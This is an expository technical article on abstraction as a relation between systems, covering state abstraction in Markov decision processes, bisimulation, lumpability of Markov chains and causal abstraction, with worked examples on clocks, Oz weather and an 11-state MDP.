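# Abstraction as a relation between systems: state abstraction, bisimulation and causal abstraction

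## What it means to describe one system in terms of another

In computer science and the theory of causation, abstraction is a relation between two systems. The more detailed one, usually called the low-level system, might be a weather process, a robot's surroundings, or a neural network with millions of parameters. The other, usually called the high-level system, is simpler and is offered as a description of the first.

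Researchers in three fields have worked out, mostly separately, what makes a description of one system in terms of another correct. State abstraction is about which details a decision-maker can safely ignore. Bisimulation, which comes from the theory of concurrent programs, is about when two states of a system behave alike. Causal abstraction is about whether a simple model correctly represents the cause-and-effect structure of a complicated one. People now use it to check whether a trained neural network carries out a human-readable algorithm. The definitions differ, but they all rely on one condition, which two clocks can illustrate.

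### Two clocks

A state of a system is its complete condition at one moment, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. A 24-hour clock has 24 states, the hours 0 to 23, and a transition rule F that advances the hour by one, returning to 0 after 23. A 12-hour clock has the states 0 to 11, where 0 stands for twelve, and a rule G that advances the hour by one, returning to 0 after 11. To describe the 24-hour clock in terms of the 12-hour clock, we need an abstraction map, a function from the states of the low-level system (the 24-hour clock) to those of the high-level system (the 12-hour clock). Here the map Π takes the remainder after division by 12, so 15 becomes 3.

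There are now two routes from an hour on the 24-hour clock to the next hour on the 12-hour clock. Tick first and convert afterwards: 15 becomes 16, which becomes 4. Or convert first and tick afterwards: 15 becomes 3, which becomes 4. The routes agree, and they agree for every hour, including the awkward one at midnight (23 becomes 0 and stays 0 on conversion; 23 converts to 11, which ticks over to 0). In symbols:

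Π(F(h)) = G(Π(h)) for every hour h.

This is the commuting condition. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, uses it to decide when a physical device, in this case a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath, carries out an abstract computation. Agreement over one tick guarantees agreement over any number of ticks, because each tick repeats the same step. For example, a hundred hours after 15:00, the 24-hour clock reads 19 and the 12-hour clock reads 7, which is what 19 converts to.

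A different description of the same clock has only two states, "day" for the hours 6 to 17 and "night" for the rest. Both 10 and 17 are day, but one tick later 11 is still day and 18 is night. No rule G can give the correct next state in both cases, because its input is "day" each time. Dehghani's general result is that a high-level rule exists exactly when any two low-level states with the same image under Π also have successors with the same image, and in that case there is only one such rule.

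The rule "day follows day and night follows night" goes wrong only at 17 and at 5, so it is correct for 22 of the 24 hours, or 92%. Over twelve ticks, however, it gives the wrong result from every starting hour. A description can therefore have a high average score over one step and be useless over many. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, measure the mismatch by the largest gap between the two routes over all the states under consideration, which reveals the day-and-night rule's failure after a single step. Even a small worst-case gap can build up over repeated steps.

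This depends only on how Π groups the hours, not on how it labels the groups. The 12-hour map sorts the 24 hours into twelve blocks, {0, 12}, {1, 13} and so on. A division into blocks that do not overlap and leave nothing out is called a partition. The same information can be expressed as an equivalence relation, which is a relation that each thing bears to itself, that holds in both directions whenever it holds in one, and that passes along chains, so that if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. "Shows the same time on a 12-hour dial as" is an equivalence relation on the 24 hours, and its blocks are the pairs above.

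A description can pass the test without being worth having. If we put all 24 hours into a single block, the high-level clock has one state and never leaves it, yet the commuting condition holds. Liu and Zhang point out that consistency requirements in general allow this kind of collapse. So anyone who proposes a description also has to say what it must preserve, and that requires a few richer kinds of system.

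### Chance, choice and cause

A Markov chain is a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Kemeny and Snell (1976) illustrate it with the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day brings rain, snow or nice weather. After a day of rain or snow, the next day has the same weather with probability 1/2 and each of the other two kinds with probability 1/4. After a nice day, the next day brings rain or snow, each with probability 1/2.

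When a system is random, the commuting condition compares probabilities instead of single states. Suppose we group the weather of Oz into good (nice) and bad (rain or snow). The chance of a nice day tomorrow is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so a forecaster predicting good or bad weather only needs to know that today is bad, and the grouped weather is a two-state chain. Grouping nice days with snowy ones fails, because the chance of rain is 1/2 after a nice day but 1/4 after snow. The property that the first grouping has and the second lacks is called lumpability.

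A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a decision-maker, the agent. In each state the agent picks an action. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state, written P(s′ | s, a), and a numerical reward, r(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its size. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, one for each state. The value V^π(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onward while following π. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, sets out the one-step calculation that links them:

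Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′.

A star marks the best that any policy can achieve, so V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over the available actions.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a standard textbook example, a grid four cells wide and three high with one cell walled off. The agent starts at the bottom left. Entering the top right corner gives a reward of 1, entering the cell below it gives −1, and either ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99. If every move succeeds, the quickest route to the reward takes five moves, so V\* at the start is 0.99⁴, about 0.961. Walking into the left-hand wall first wastes a move, so Q\* for that action is about 0.951.

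A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces any negative result with zero, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. For inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0. The two activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so together they determine whether the inputs are the same or different, which neither activation does alone.

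The same paper gives a good small example of a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The four inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the circuit computes B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value, and leaves the others unchanged. Holding B₂ at 1 here, regardless of A₃ and A₄, changes C to 1.

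### What a description can preserve

A decision-maker needs the least from an abstraction, only the values that guide choices, but preserving V\* alone may not be enough. In Abel's grid, the cell just above the start and the cell just to the right of the start are both four moves from the reward, so both have V\* of about 0.970, and merging them preserves V\*. But the optimal move is up from the first cell and right from the second, because a wall blocks the alternative in each case. An agent that sees only the merged block cannot tell which move to make. Requiring merged cells to have the same Q\* for every action would rule out this merger.

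Rosas argues that such cases are common. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right or left leg, depending on which foot is planted. Grouping states alone cannot capture this, so he groups actions as well as states.

Preserving the step-by-step behaviour is a stricter requirement. Suppose a traveller is at one of two bus stops, each a single ride from home. The rides take equally long, but one goes over a bridge and the other through a tunnel. The stops are interchangeable for getting home, and every value agrees, but they are interchangeable for predicting where the traveller will be in ten minutes only if the description also merges the bridge with the tunnel. The clocks and the weather of Oz met this stricter requirement. In an MDP, merged states must have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each block for every action the agent can take. The resulting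 equivalence between states is a bisimulation.

Explaining or repairing a system requires a description that also matches the effects of interventions. For example, a switch might turn on an indicator light and a motor, with the motor taking its signal either directly from the switch or from the indicator's circuit. As long as nobody interferes, the two wirings behave identically, with switch, light and motor all on or all off. But cutting the power to the indicator stops the motor only if the motor takes its signal from the indicator's circuit. A model with the wrong wiring would therefore match every observation made without intervening.

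The commuting condition also applies here, with interventions in place of ticks. One path is to intervene on the low-level system, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model and run that. Geiger and colleagues require both paths to give the same outcome for every intervention in a specified set. The choice of set is part of the claim, because a model can be accurate for some interventions but not others.

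### Where the ideas come from

Kemeny and Snell's textbook on finite Markov chains, first published in 1960, has a section on combining states. In economics, Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, studied systems that almost separate into independent subsystems, and showed how to represent such a system as its subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each. Computer scientists came to the subject by asking when two programs are interchangeable. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, credit Kim Larsen and Arne Skou with opening the study of the probabilistic case. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, already tied the equivalence of processes to the tests that could tell them apart. Judea Pearl, Peter Spirtes, James Woodward and others developed causal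 models with explicit interventions in their work on how to reason about cause and effect. Geiger and colleagues connect causal abstraction to the earlier work in economics, citing Simon and Ando for the idea that abstractions often arise by ignoring low-level distinctions.

### A one-way relation, and who stands where

Abstraction usually runs in one direction. A reading of 3 on a 12-hour clock could mean hour 3 or hour 15 on a 24-hour clock. No map from the 12-hour clock to the 24-hour clock satisfies the commuting condition, because twelve ticks return the 12-hour clock to its starting point but leave the 24-hour clock half a day from where it began. The exception is a description that loses no information, such as a 12-hour time with "a.m." or "p.m.", which converts to 24-hour time and back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish this kind of two-way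 translation from abstraction proper, which they describe as "lossy".

A low-level system can have more than one correct description. For example, the hour's remainder after division by 8 describes a 24-hour clock just as well as its remainder after division by 12, and neither remainder can be recovered from the other.

Typically, an agent holds the high-level description, and the world is the low-level system. Abel imagines a hiker heading back to camp who needs only six states: a few regions of the woods, the bridge and the camp. In the hiker's description, the state stays the same when the clouds shift or a bird flies past. Whether the six states are adequate depends on the hiker's goal, and a hiker studying birds would need different ones.

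When people want to understand a neural network, the network is the low-level system and a candidate algorithm is the high-level one. A brain can also be the low-level system. Neuroscientists fit maps from recorded brain activity to the features of a computational model, and when that model is a neural network, the network is the high-level system.

This relation is difficult to apply to brains because it holds between two mathematical models, so someone must first supply a causal model of the brain. Researchers can skip that step with artificial networks, because anyone with access can inspect the weights and activations, set an activation to any value, and rerun the computation.

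Two systems can give the same outputs but use different algorithms. If we rewire the four-input circuit to compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, its output stays the same for all sixteen input combinations, since both versions output 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both output 1. But if we hold the first intermediate variable at 1, the original circuit still outputs 1, while the rewired one outputs 0.

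## State abstraction in Markov decision processes

A state abstraction sorts the states of an MDP into blocks, and the agent then treats each block as a single state. Researchers have proposed many rules for deciding which states may share a block. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought these proposals into one framework with five types of grouping. From strictest to loosest, they differ in what merged states must have in common:

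1. Model-preserving: merged states meet the bisimulation condition of equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each block, for every action.
2. Policy-value: merged states have the same Q^π for every action, under every policy π in a class that needs some care to specify.
3. Optimal-Q: merged states have the same Q\* for every action.
4. Optimal-action-and-value: merged states share an optimal action and have the same V\*.
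5. Optimal-action: merged states share an optimal action, whatever it is worth in each of them.

A grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets all the conditions below it. Conditions further down the list therefore let more states share a block, but the blocks carry less information.

### Eleven states

The following MDP has two actions, a and b, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its transitions are deterministic. The states z and z′ are absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves them, and yield zero reward.

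| State | Reward for a, b | Next state | Q\* for a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1, 0 | z | 1, 0 |
| u′ | 1, 0 | z′ | 1, 0 |
| w | 1, 1 | z | 1, 1 |
| q | 1, 0.5 | z | 1, 0.5 |
| t | 5, 0 | z | 5, 0 |
| v | 0.1, 0 | w after a, z after b | 1, 0 |
| c1 | 0, 0 | u | 0.9, 0.9 |
| c2 | 0, 0 | v | 0.9, 0.9 |
| c3 | 0, 0 | u′ | 0.9, 0.9 |
| z, z′ | 0, 0 | itself | 0, 0 |

In most rows Q\* equals the immediate reward. But in v, action a gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and leads to w, which has value 1, so the total for a is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

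The coarsest model-preserving grouping has eight blocks. The states z and z′ can merge because neither gives a reward or leads to another state. Then u can merge with u′, since they have the same reward and now lead to the same block, and this in turn lets c1 merge with c3. But v has a reward of 0.1 and u has a reward of 1, so v stays alone, and c2 stays alone because it leads to v. The states w, q and t also stay alone because each has a reward that no other state has.

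Optimal-Q grouping ignores how a value comes about. The state v joins u and u′, c2 joins c1 and c3, and six blocks remain.

For the two loosest groupings, let a count as the optimal action wherever a and b tie. Grouping states by optimal action and its value gives four blocks: {u, u′, v, w, q}, where a is optimal with a value of 1, {c1, c2, c3}, {t} and {z, z′}. Grouping by optimal action alone puts all 11 states in one block, because a is optimal everywhere.

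### Which policies "every policy" includes

Policy-value grouping is harder to define. Abel defines it as equal Q-values under any policy, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, also refers to all policies. Taken literally, this definition breaks the hierarchy. Under a policy that picks a in u and b in u′, u is worth 1 and u′ is worth 0, so every action in c1 is worth 0.9 and every action in c3 is worth 0. The literal definition therefore separates c1 from c3, although the model-preserving grouping merges them. It also merges u with v, which the model-preserving grouping keeps apart, because w gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does there, so taking a in v is worth 1 under every policy. The literal definition also happens to give eight blocks, but they are different blocks.

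The remedy is to consider only policies that are constant on blocks, which treat merged states alike. An agent that knows only its current block can follow only these policies. With this restriction, a model-preserving grouping always preserves Q^π. Values with no steps to go are all zero, so they are equal within each block. If values with n steps to go are equal within each block, so are values with n + 1 steps to go, because merged states have the same policy and, for each action, the same reward and the same probability of reaching each block. By induction, values are equal within each block for any number of steps.

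Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove a closely related result for observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, such as a changing video background. If the policy ignores the noise, two observations of the same underlying state count as identical under that policy. They point out that an optimal policy may not ignore the noise, because when two actions tie for best, the policy can choose between them based on the background.

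In the 11-state MDP, the restricted definition gives the same six blocks as optimal-Q grouping, but a small change to the MDP makes the two groupings differ. Suppose that action a in v leads to q instead of w. If later actions are optimal, a is still worth 1 in v. But under a policy that chooses b in q, it is worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, while a in u is still worth 1. So u and v have equal optimal Q-values but unequal values under some policies. This matters when evaluating a particular policy, perhaps a mediocre one, rather than finding the best. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for policy evaluation.

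### Planning and learning with blocks

To plan with a grouping, an agent needs an MDP whose states are the blocks. Abel builds this MDP by giving each original state a weight, with the weights in each block summing to 1. A block's rewards and transition probabilities are the weighted averages of its members' rewards and transition probabilities.

In the four-block grouping, the states u, u′, v, w and q share a block and have equal weights. Action a gives an average reward of (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.82 and leads back into the block only from v, which has weight 0.2. The block's value V under a therefore satisfies V = 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, so V = 1, which equals the value of each state in the block. Action b gives an average reward of only 0.3 and leads to {z, z′}. The planner therefore chooses a, which is the right action in all five states.

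Walsh and colleagues state the general result that, for the first four types of grouping, planning in the abstract MDP yields a policy that is optimal in the original one. For the optimal-action-and-value grouping, this can fail when actions tie. If w had all the weight in its block, a and b would both appear to have value 1, and a planner that chose b would receive no reward in u. Giving every merged state some weight prevents this.

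The optimal-action grouping has no such guarantee. With all states in one block, each action leads back to that block, so a planner compares only average immediate rewards. This causes no error in the MDP above, because the reward for a is never lower than the reward for b. But suppose the reward for b in v were 0.5 instead of 0. Action a would still be optimal in v, because its total value is 1. A planner that used v to represent the whole block would compare immediate rewards of 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b and choose b everywhere, receiving 0 in t instead of 5. The planner also chooses b everywhere if it averages over the block with more than about 65% of the weight on v and the rest shared equally among the other states.

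Learning from experience is more demanding. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate for each state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With blocks in place of states, the five types of grouping fare as follows, according to Walsh and colleagues:

| What the grouping preserves | Blocks in the example | Planning | Q-learning |
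|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 8 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q under every policy constant on blocks | 6 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q | 6 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action and its value | 4 | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| Optimal action only | 1 | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

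The block {u, u′, v, w, q} shows why convergence can fail. Action a has value 1 in all five states, so its estimate converges. Action b has value 0 in u, 0.5 in q and 1 in w, so its estimate depends on which of these states the agent has visited recently. This estimate converges if the agent's behaviour is fixed, but it can keep drifting if the behaviour keeps changing.

Even the single block can represent an optimal policy, "always choose a", but that policy is hard to find using values. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts policies directly, may still work with such a grouping. Abel points out more generally that being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning one but not sufficient.

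### When states are only nearly alike

In practice two states rarely have exactly equal values, so it is natural to merge states that are close. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent plans with the blocks and follows the resulting policy π in the original MDP, then from every state s

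V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound on the agent's loss. Averaging over a block can introduce an error of ε, and planning carries such errors back from later steps, so the Q-values of the abstract MDP can be wrong by ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). If the best action's Q-value is too low by that amount and another action's is too high by the same amount, the agent can lose 2ε/(1 − γ) with a single choice. It can make a similar mistake at every later step, which adds the second factor and gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² on the total discounted loss.

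With γ = 0.9 the bound is 200ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 20,000ε. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

For states whose rewards and probabilities of reaching each block differ by at most ε, the bound is

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

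where |S| is the number of original states. Small errors in probability can add up over many blocks, and each can concern a state worth as much as 1/(1 − γ). For an MDP with 11 states and γ = 0.9 this comes to 20,000ε, a hundred times the bound for similar Q-values. It may seem odd that the model, which is the stricter thing to preserve exactly, has the weaker guarantee. The reason is that the proof first converts a similarity of models into a looser similarity of Q-values and then applies the earlier bound.

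These are worst-case bounds, and the actual loss can be far smaller. In the 11-state MDP, merging w with q gives ε = 0.5, because action b is worth 1 in one and 0.5 in the other. The bound allows a loss of 100, although even a reward of 5 at every step would be worth only 50. If q has any weight, the planner chooses action a for the merged block and loses nothing.

Abel and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments with γ = 0.95. In Taxi, a standard test problem in which the agent ferries passengers around a grid, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states with no loss of value. At 0.02 the bound allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Performance fell sharply beyond that range, which the paper attributes to the fact that an agent earns nothing if it loses the information it needs to reach the goal. In a randomly generated MDP with 100 states, no two states had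 identical Q-values, so exact grouping did not reduce the number of states. There the loss grew smoothly with ε, since many policies were nearly optimal. However, the researchers solved each MDP before grouping its states, so the experiments measure how much compression is possible, not how much computation it saves.

Unlike exact grouping, approximate grouping relies on closeness, which is not an equivalence relation. If ε is 0.05, a state with value 1.00 can merge with one at 1.04, and that one with a third at 1.08, but the three cannot all share a block. The blocks therefore depend on the order in which an algorithm considers the states. Abel's thesis describes how to avoid this by rounding Q-values into bins and merging states whose values fall in the same bins. However, states with nearly equal values are separated if those values fall on either side of a bin's edge.

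The loss also depends on how the agent converts a policy for blocks into actions in the original states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* proves a strictly better guarantee for a "smart" conversion than for a naive one.

### Relabelling the actions

All five types of grouping compare action a in one state with action a in another, so they miss symmetries like the one between the left and right legs in walking. For example, add to the 11-state MDP a state that gives reward 0 for a and 1 for b and then moves to z. This state is u with the two actions swapped, but even the coarsest grouping separates it from u.

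An MDP homomorphism, a notion that Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed, allows for such swaps. It consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions available in s to abstract actions. Writing r̄ and P̄ for the rewards and probabilities of the abstract MDP, the maps must satisfy two conditions for every state s, action a and abstract state B:

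r̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s, a)

P̄(B | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summing over the states s′ that f sends to B.

This is the same commuting condition as before, but with actions translated as well as states. If every g_s maps each action to itself, the conditions reduce to those for a model-preserving grouping.

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the idea with a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. In a three-by-three grid with the goal in the top right corner, a reward of 1 for entering it, and γ = 0.9, the cell above the bottom left corner (A) and the cell to the right of that corner (B) are both three moves from the goal and worth 0.81. But moving south from A leads to the corner and is worth about 0.656, while moving south from B hits the wall and is worth 0.729, so optimal-Q grouping cannot merge A and B.

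Reflection in the diagonal exchanges A with B, north with east, and south with west. Going east from A therefore matches going north from B, and going south from A matches going west from B. The nine cells become six abstract states, and the 36 cell-action pairs become 18. To use a policy for the smaller problem, the agent translates each abstract action back, so "east" means east in A and north in B.

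Homomorphisms can also arise without symmetry. Ravindran describes two similar MDPs, one symmetric and the other with no significant symmetry, that reduce to the same smaller MDP. He also extends the idea to approximately symmetric problems, such as a grid with a slight irregularity on one side, and bounds the resulting loss.

How much these exact methods shrink a problem depends heavily on the task. Rosas compared them on three small benchmarks and found that merging states by exact bisimulation gave no reduction in any of them. Homomorphisms reduced the number of state–action pairs to 95% of the original in Four Rooms, a navigation task, to 33% in Taxi, and to 20% in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a door.

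Rosas's own method uses soft abstractions, in which a state or action can belong to several blocks with different probabilities. It relies on a bound that splits the error in estimated values into two parts, both multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The first part measures how far the agent is from having solved the abstract problem, and the second measures how much the abstraction distorts the original. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when the first part has fallen to about the size of the second, since more training on the current abstraction would then gain little. By the time the agent's policy was optimal, the effective number of state–action pairs, which Rosas calculates from the information the abstraction retains, was 32% of the original number in Four Rooms, 16% in Taxi and 13% in DoorKey. Acting well in these tasks therefore did not require most of the detail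 that an exact grouping preserved. However, all of these tasks are small enough to list every state in a table, and Rosas leaves larger problems to future work.

### What good blocks reveal about a system

A grouping that supports good decisions shows which features of a system matter to a task. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each state also has a colour and a counter. The agent can move, change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or advance the counter for a fixed penalty. Changing the colour and advancing the counter are never worthwhile. Optimal-Q grouping discards the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of a useless action. Optimal-action-and-value grouping discards both and keeps only the agent's position. Optimal-action grouping keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that alone produces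 a suboptimal policy.

Rosas found a more surprising set of relevant features in a ring of computers, where machines fail more often when their neighbours are down and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. He measured what the learned abstract states had in common and found that they carried the most information about local patterns of failure, such as how often each arrangement of three adjacent machines occurred, and about the total number of machines down. The abstract actions reflected the condition of the target machine's neighbours more than its position in the ring. Failures do spread locally in this system, but nobody had programmed the method to look for local structure.

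But equal values are poor evidence that states have the same rewards and transitions. In the six-block grouping of the 11-state MDP, u, u′ and v share a block. If they are weighted equally, action a in the abstract MDP has an immediate reward of 0.7 and leads to w with probability 1/3. Its value is correct, 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1, but none of the three states gives a reward of 0.7. The block also hides v's dependence on w. If w stopped giving a reward, the value of a would fall from 1 to 0.1 in v and stay at 1 in u. Of the two groupings, only the eight-block one would remain correct after this change.

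The eight blocks also lose a distinction, since they merge z with z′. This is harmless only while both states give zero reward. If z′ began to give a nonzero reward, u would no longer be interchangeable with u′, nor c1 with c3, and a record of the blocks the agent had visited would not show whether it had ended in z or z′.

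## Bisimulation and lumpability

The eight-block grouping of the 11-state MDP gives correct predictions because states in the same block have the same probability of reaching each block. Kemeny and Snell had already worked out this requirement for Markov chains, which have no actions or rewards.

### When blocks form a chain of their own

Let P(C | s) be the probability of moving from state s into block C in one step. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates a theorem from Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains*: a chain is lumpable with respect to a partition exactly when, for every pair of blocks B and C, P(C | s) is the same for every s in B. These shared values are the transition probabilities between blocks.

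The table gives the chances of nice weather, rain and snow tomorrow in the Land of Oz and in an imaginary country next door.

| Today | Tomorrow in Oz (nice, rain, snow) | Tomorrow next door (nice, rain, snow) |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The two-state chain for Oz merges rain and snow into "bad". It always goes from good to bad, and goes from bad to good with probability 1/4. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that lumpability also preserves long-run frequencies in general. Oz has nice weather on 1/5 of days, rain on 2/5 and snow on 2/5, so the two-state chain is good 1/5 of the time and bad 4/5.

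The weather in Oz is a Markov process, but merging nice days with snowy ones, which is not lumpable, produces a process whose future depends on its past as well as its current state. If a forecaster records only whether it rained, then on the first day without rain, nice weather and snow are equally likely, so the chance of rain tomorrow is 3/8. If tomorrow also passes without rain, it is snowy with probability 4/5, because a nice day never follows another nice day and follows snow only a quarter of the time. The chance of rain the day after is then 3/10. The forecaster therefore predicts better by remembering when it last rained.

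Symmetry is a common source of lumpable partitions. For example, suppose ten people each hold one of two opinions, and at each step one person, picked at random, copies the opinion of another. There are 1,024 possible arrangements of opinions. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, swapping two people changes no probabilities, so the number of people with the first opinion is itself a Markov chain, with 11 states. If some people meet more often than others, that number alone generally no longer determines the probabilities of its next value. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* concludes that a useful exact reduction becomes less likely as the individuals and their connections become more varied.

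### Weak lumpability

Kemeny and Snell's condition guarantees strong lumpability, meaning that the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain for every starting distribution of the original chain. Weak lumpability requires only that the sequence be a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities for at least one starting distribution.

In the country next door to Oz, nice weather never follows rain but follows snow half the time, so merging rain and snow fails the strong condition. However, rain and snow are equally likely tomorrow whatever today's weather is, so someone who knows only that today is bad should give rain and snow equal odds. The chance of a nice day tomorrow is then the average of 0 and 1/2, or 1/4. Knowing which earlier days were nice or bad doesn't change this forecast. The resulting two-state chain is the same as the one for Oz.

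This works if the first day is nice, or if it is bad with rain and snow equally likely. If the first day is known to be rainy, a nice second day is impossible, and the figure of 1/4 applies only to later bad days. Weak lumpability therefore depends on both the system and how it starts, so setting the state by hand can break it.

In *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups*, Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024) study the same distinction with a card counter who sees only the top card after each shuffle. If the shuffle moves a random card to the top, the order of the deck doesn't affect which card appears next, so the sequence of top cards is strongly lumpable. If it moves the top card to a random position, the next top card depends heavily on the order. With four cards in the order queen, jack, ace, king, for example, the jack comes up next with probability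 3/4. But if the deck starts in a uniformly random order, the cards below the top stay random as far as the counter can tell, and remembering earlier top cards doesn't help predict the next one.

When every state of a chain can eventually lead to every other, one can test for weak lumpability by starting the chain from its long-run distribution. If the blocks do not form a Markov chain from that start, they do not form one from any start. The forecaster who recorded only whether it rained would face the same memory effect in Oz's long-run weather, so the chain is not even weakly lumpable when nice days are merged with snow.

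Weak lumpability has practical uses. Feret, Koeppl and colleagues (2010), in *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems*, apply it to a model of cell signalling in which 76 rules generate 2,768 kinds of molecule and 42,956 reactions. Their criterion concerns the transitions into the merged states, whereas the strong condition concerns the transitions out of them.

### From lumpability to bisimulation

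Lumpability tests a partition that someone has already chosen, and a partition with a single block always passes, as with the clocks. Bisimulation also requires merged states to look alike. In the setting that Larsen and Skou described in full in 1991, each state allows some actions and not others, and an allowed action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. An equivalence relation is a probabilistic bisimulation if related states allow the same actions and, for each of those actions, have equal probabilities of entering each equivalence class.

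Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig (2003) gave the version for MDPs, in which rewards take the place of acceptance and refusal. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, state it as follows. An equivalence relation is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s₁ to s₂, every action a and every equivalence class G satisfy

r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a),

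where P(G | s, a) is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over the states s′ in G. If there is only one action, the second line is Kemeny and Snell's condition.

The definition is circular because G is a class of the relation being tested. Several relations can therefore satisfy it. In the 11-state MDP, the eight-block grouping does, and so does the grouping that leaves every state by itself. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation relates them, and "is bisimilar to" is itself the largest bisimulation. Its blocks form the coarsest partition that satisfies the definition.

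### Finding the coarsest partition

Partition refinement finds the coarsest partition by starting with blocks that are too large and splitting them. On the 11-state MDP, it first groups states with the same rewards for a and for b. It then splits any block whose members differ in their probabilities of reaching the current blocks, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

| Step | Blocks | Number |
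|---|---|---|
| Group by rewards | {u, u′}, {w}, {q}, {t}, {v}, {c1, c2, c3, z, z′} | 6 |
| Split by next block | {u, u′}, {w}, {q}, {t}, {v}, {c1, c3}, {c2}, {z, z′} | 8 |
| Split again | No change | 8 |

The second step splits the large block of states without rewards. The agent moves from c1 and c3 to {u, u′} and from c2 to {v}, while in z and z′ it stays in the large block. The third step splits nothing, since u and u′ both lead to {z, z′}, and c1 and c3 both lead to {u, u′}.

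The procedure never separates bisimilar states. They start in the same block because they have equal rewards. As long as no bisimilar states have been separated, they have equal probabilities of reaching each block, so the next step doesn't separate them either. The procedure also terminates, because each step that changes anything adds at least one block, and there cannot be more blocks than states.

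Starting with all states separate and merging those that lead to the same place would miss the answer. At the start, z leads only to z and z′ only to z′, so they don't get merged, and u and u′ then stay separate because they also lead to different places. Partition refinement starts by treating z and z′ as equivalent and never finds a difference that would separate them.

The states c1 and c2 are in different blocks even though both are worth 0.9. Taking action a twice from c1 yields rewards of 0 and then 1. From c2 it yields 0 and then 0.1, and a third step yields 1. The two values are equal only because the discount factor γ is 0.9. With γ = 0.5, c1 would be worth 0.5 and c2 only 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3. The definition of bisimulation does not include the discount factor, so the eight blocks remain correct for any γ.

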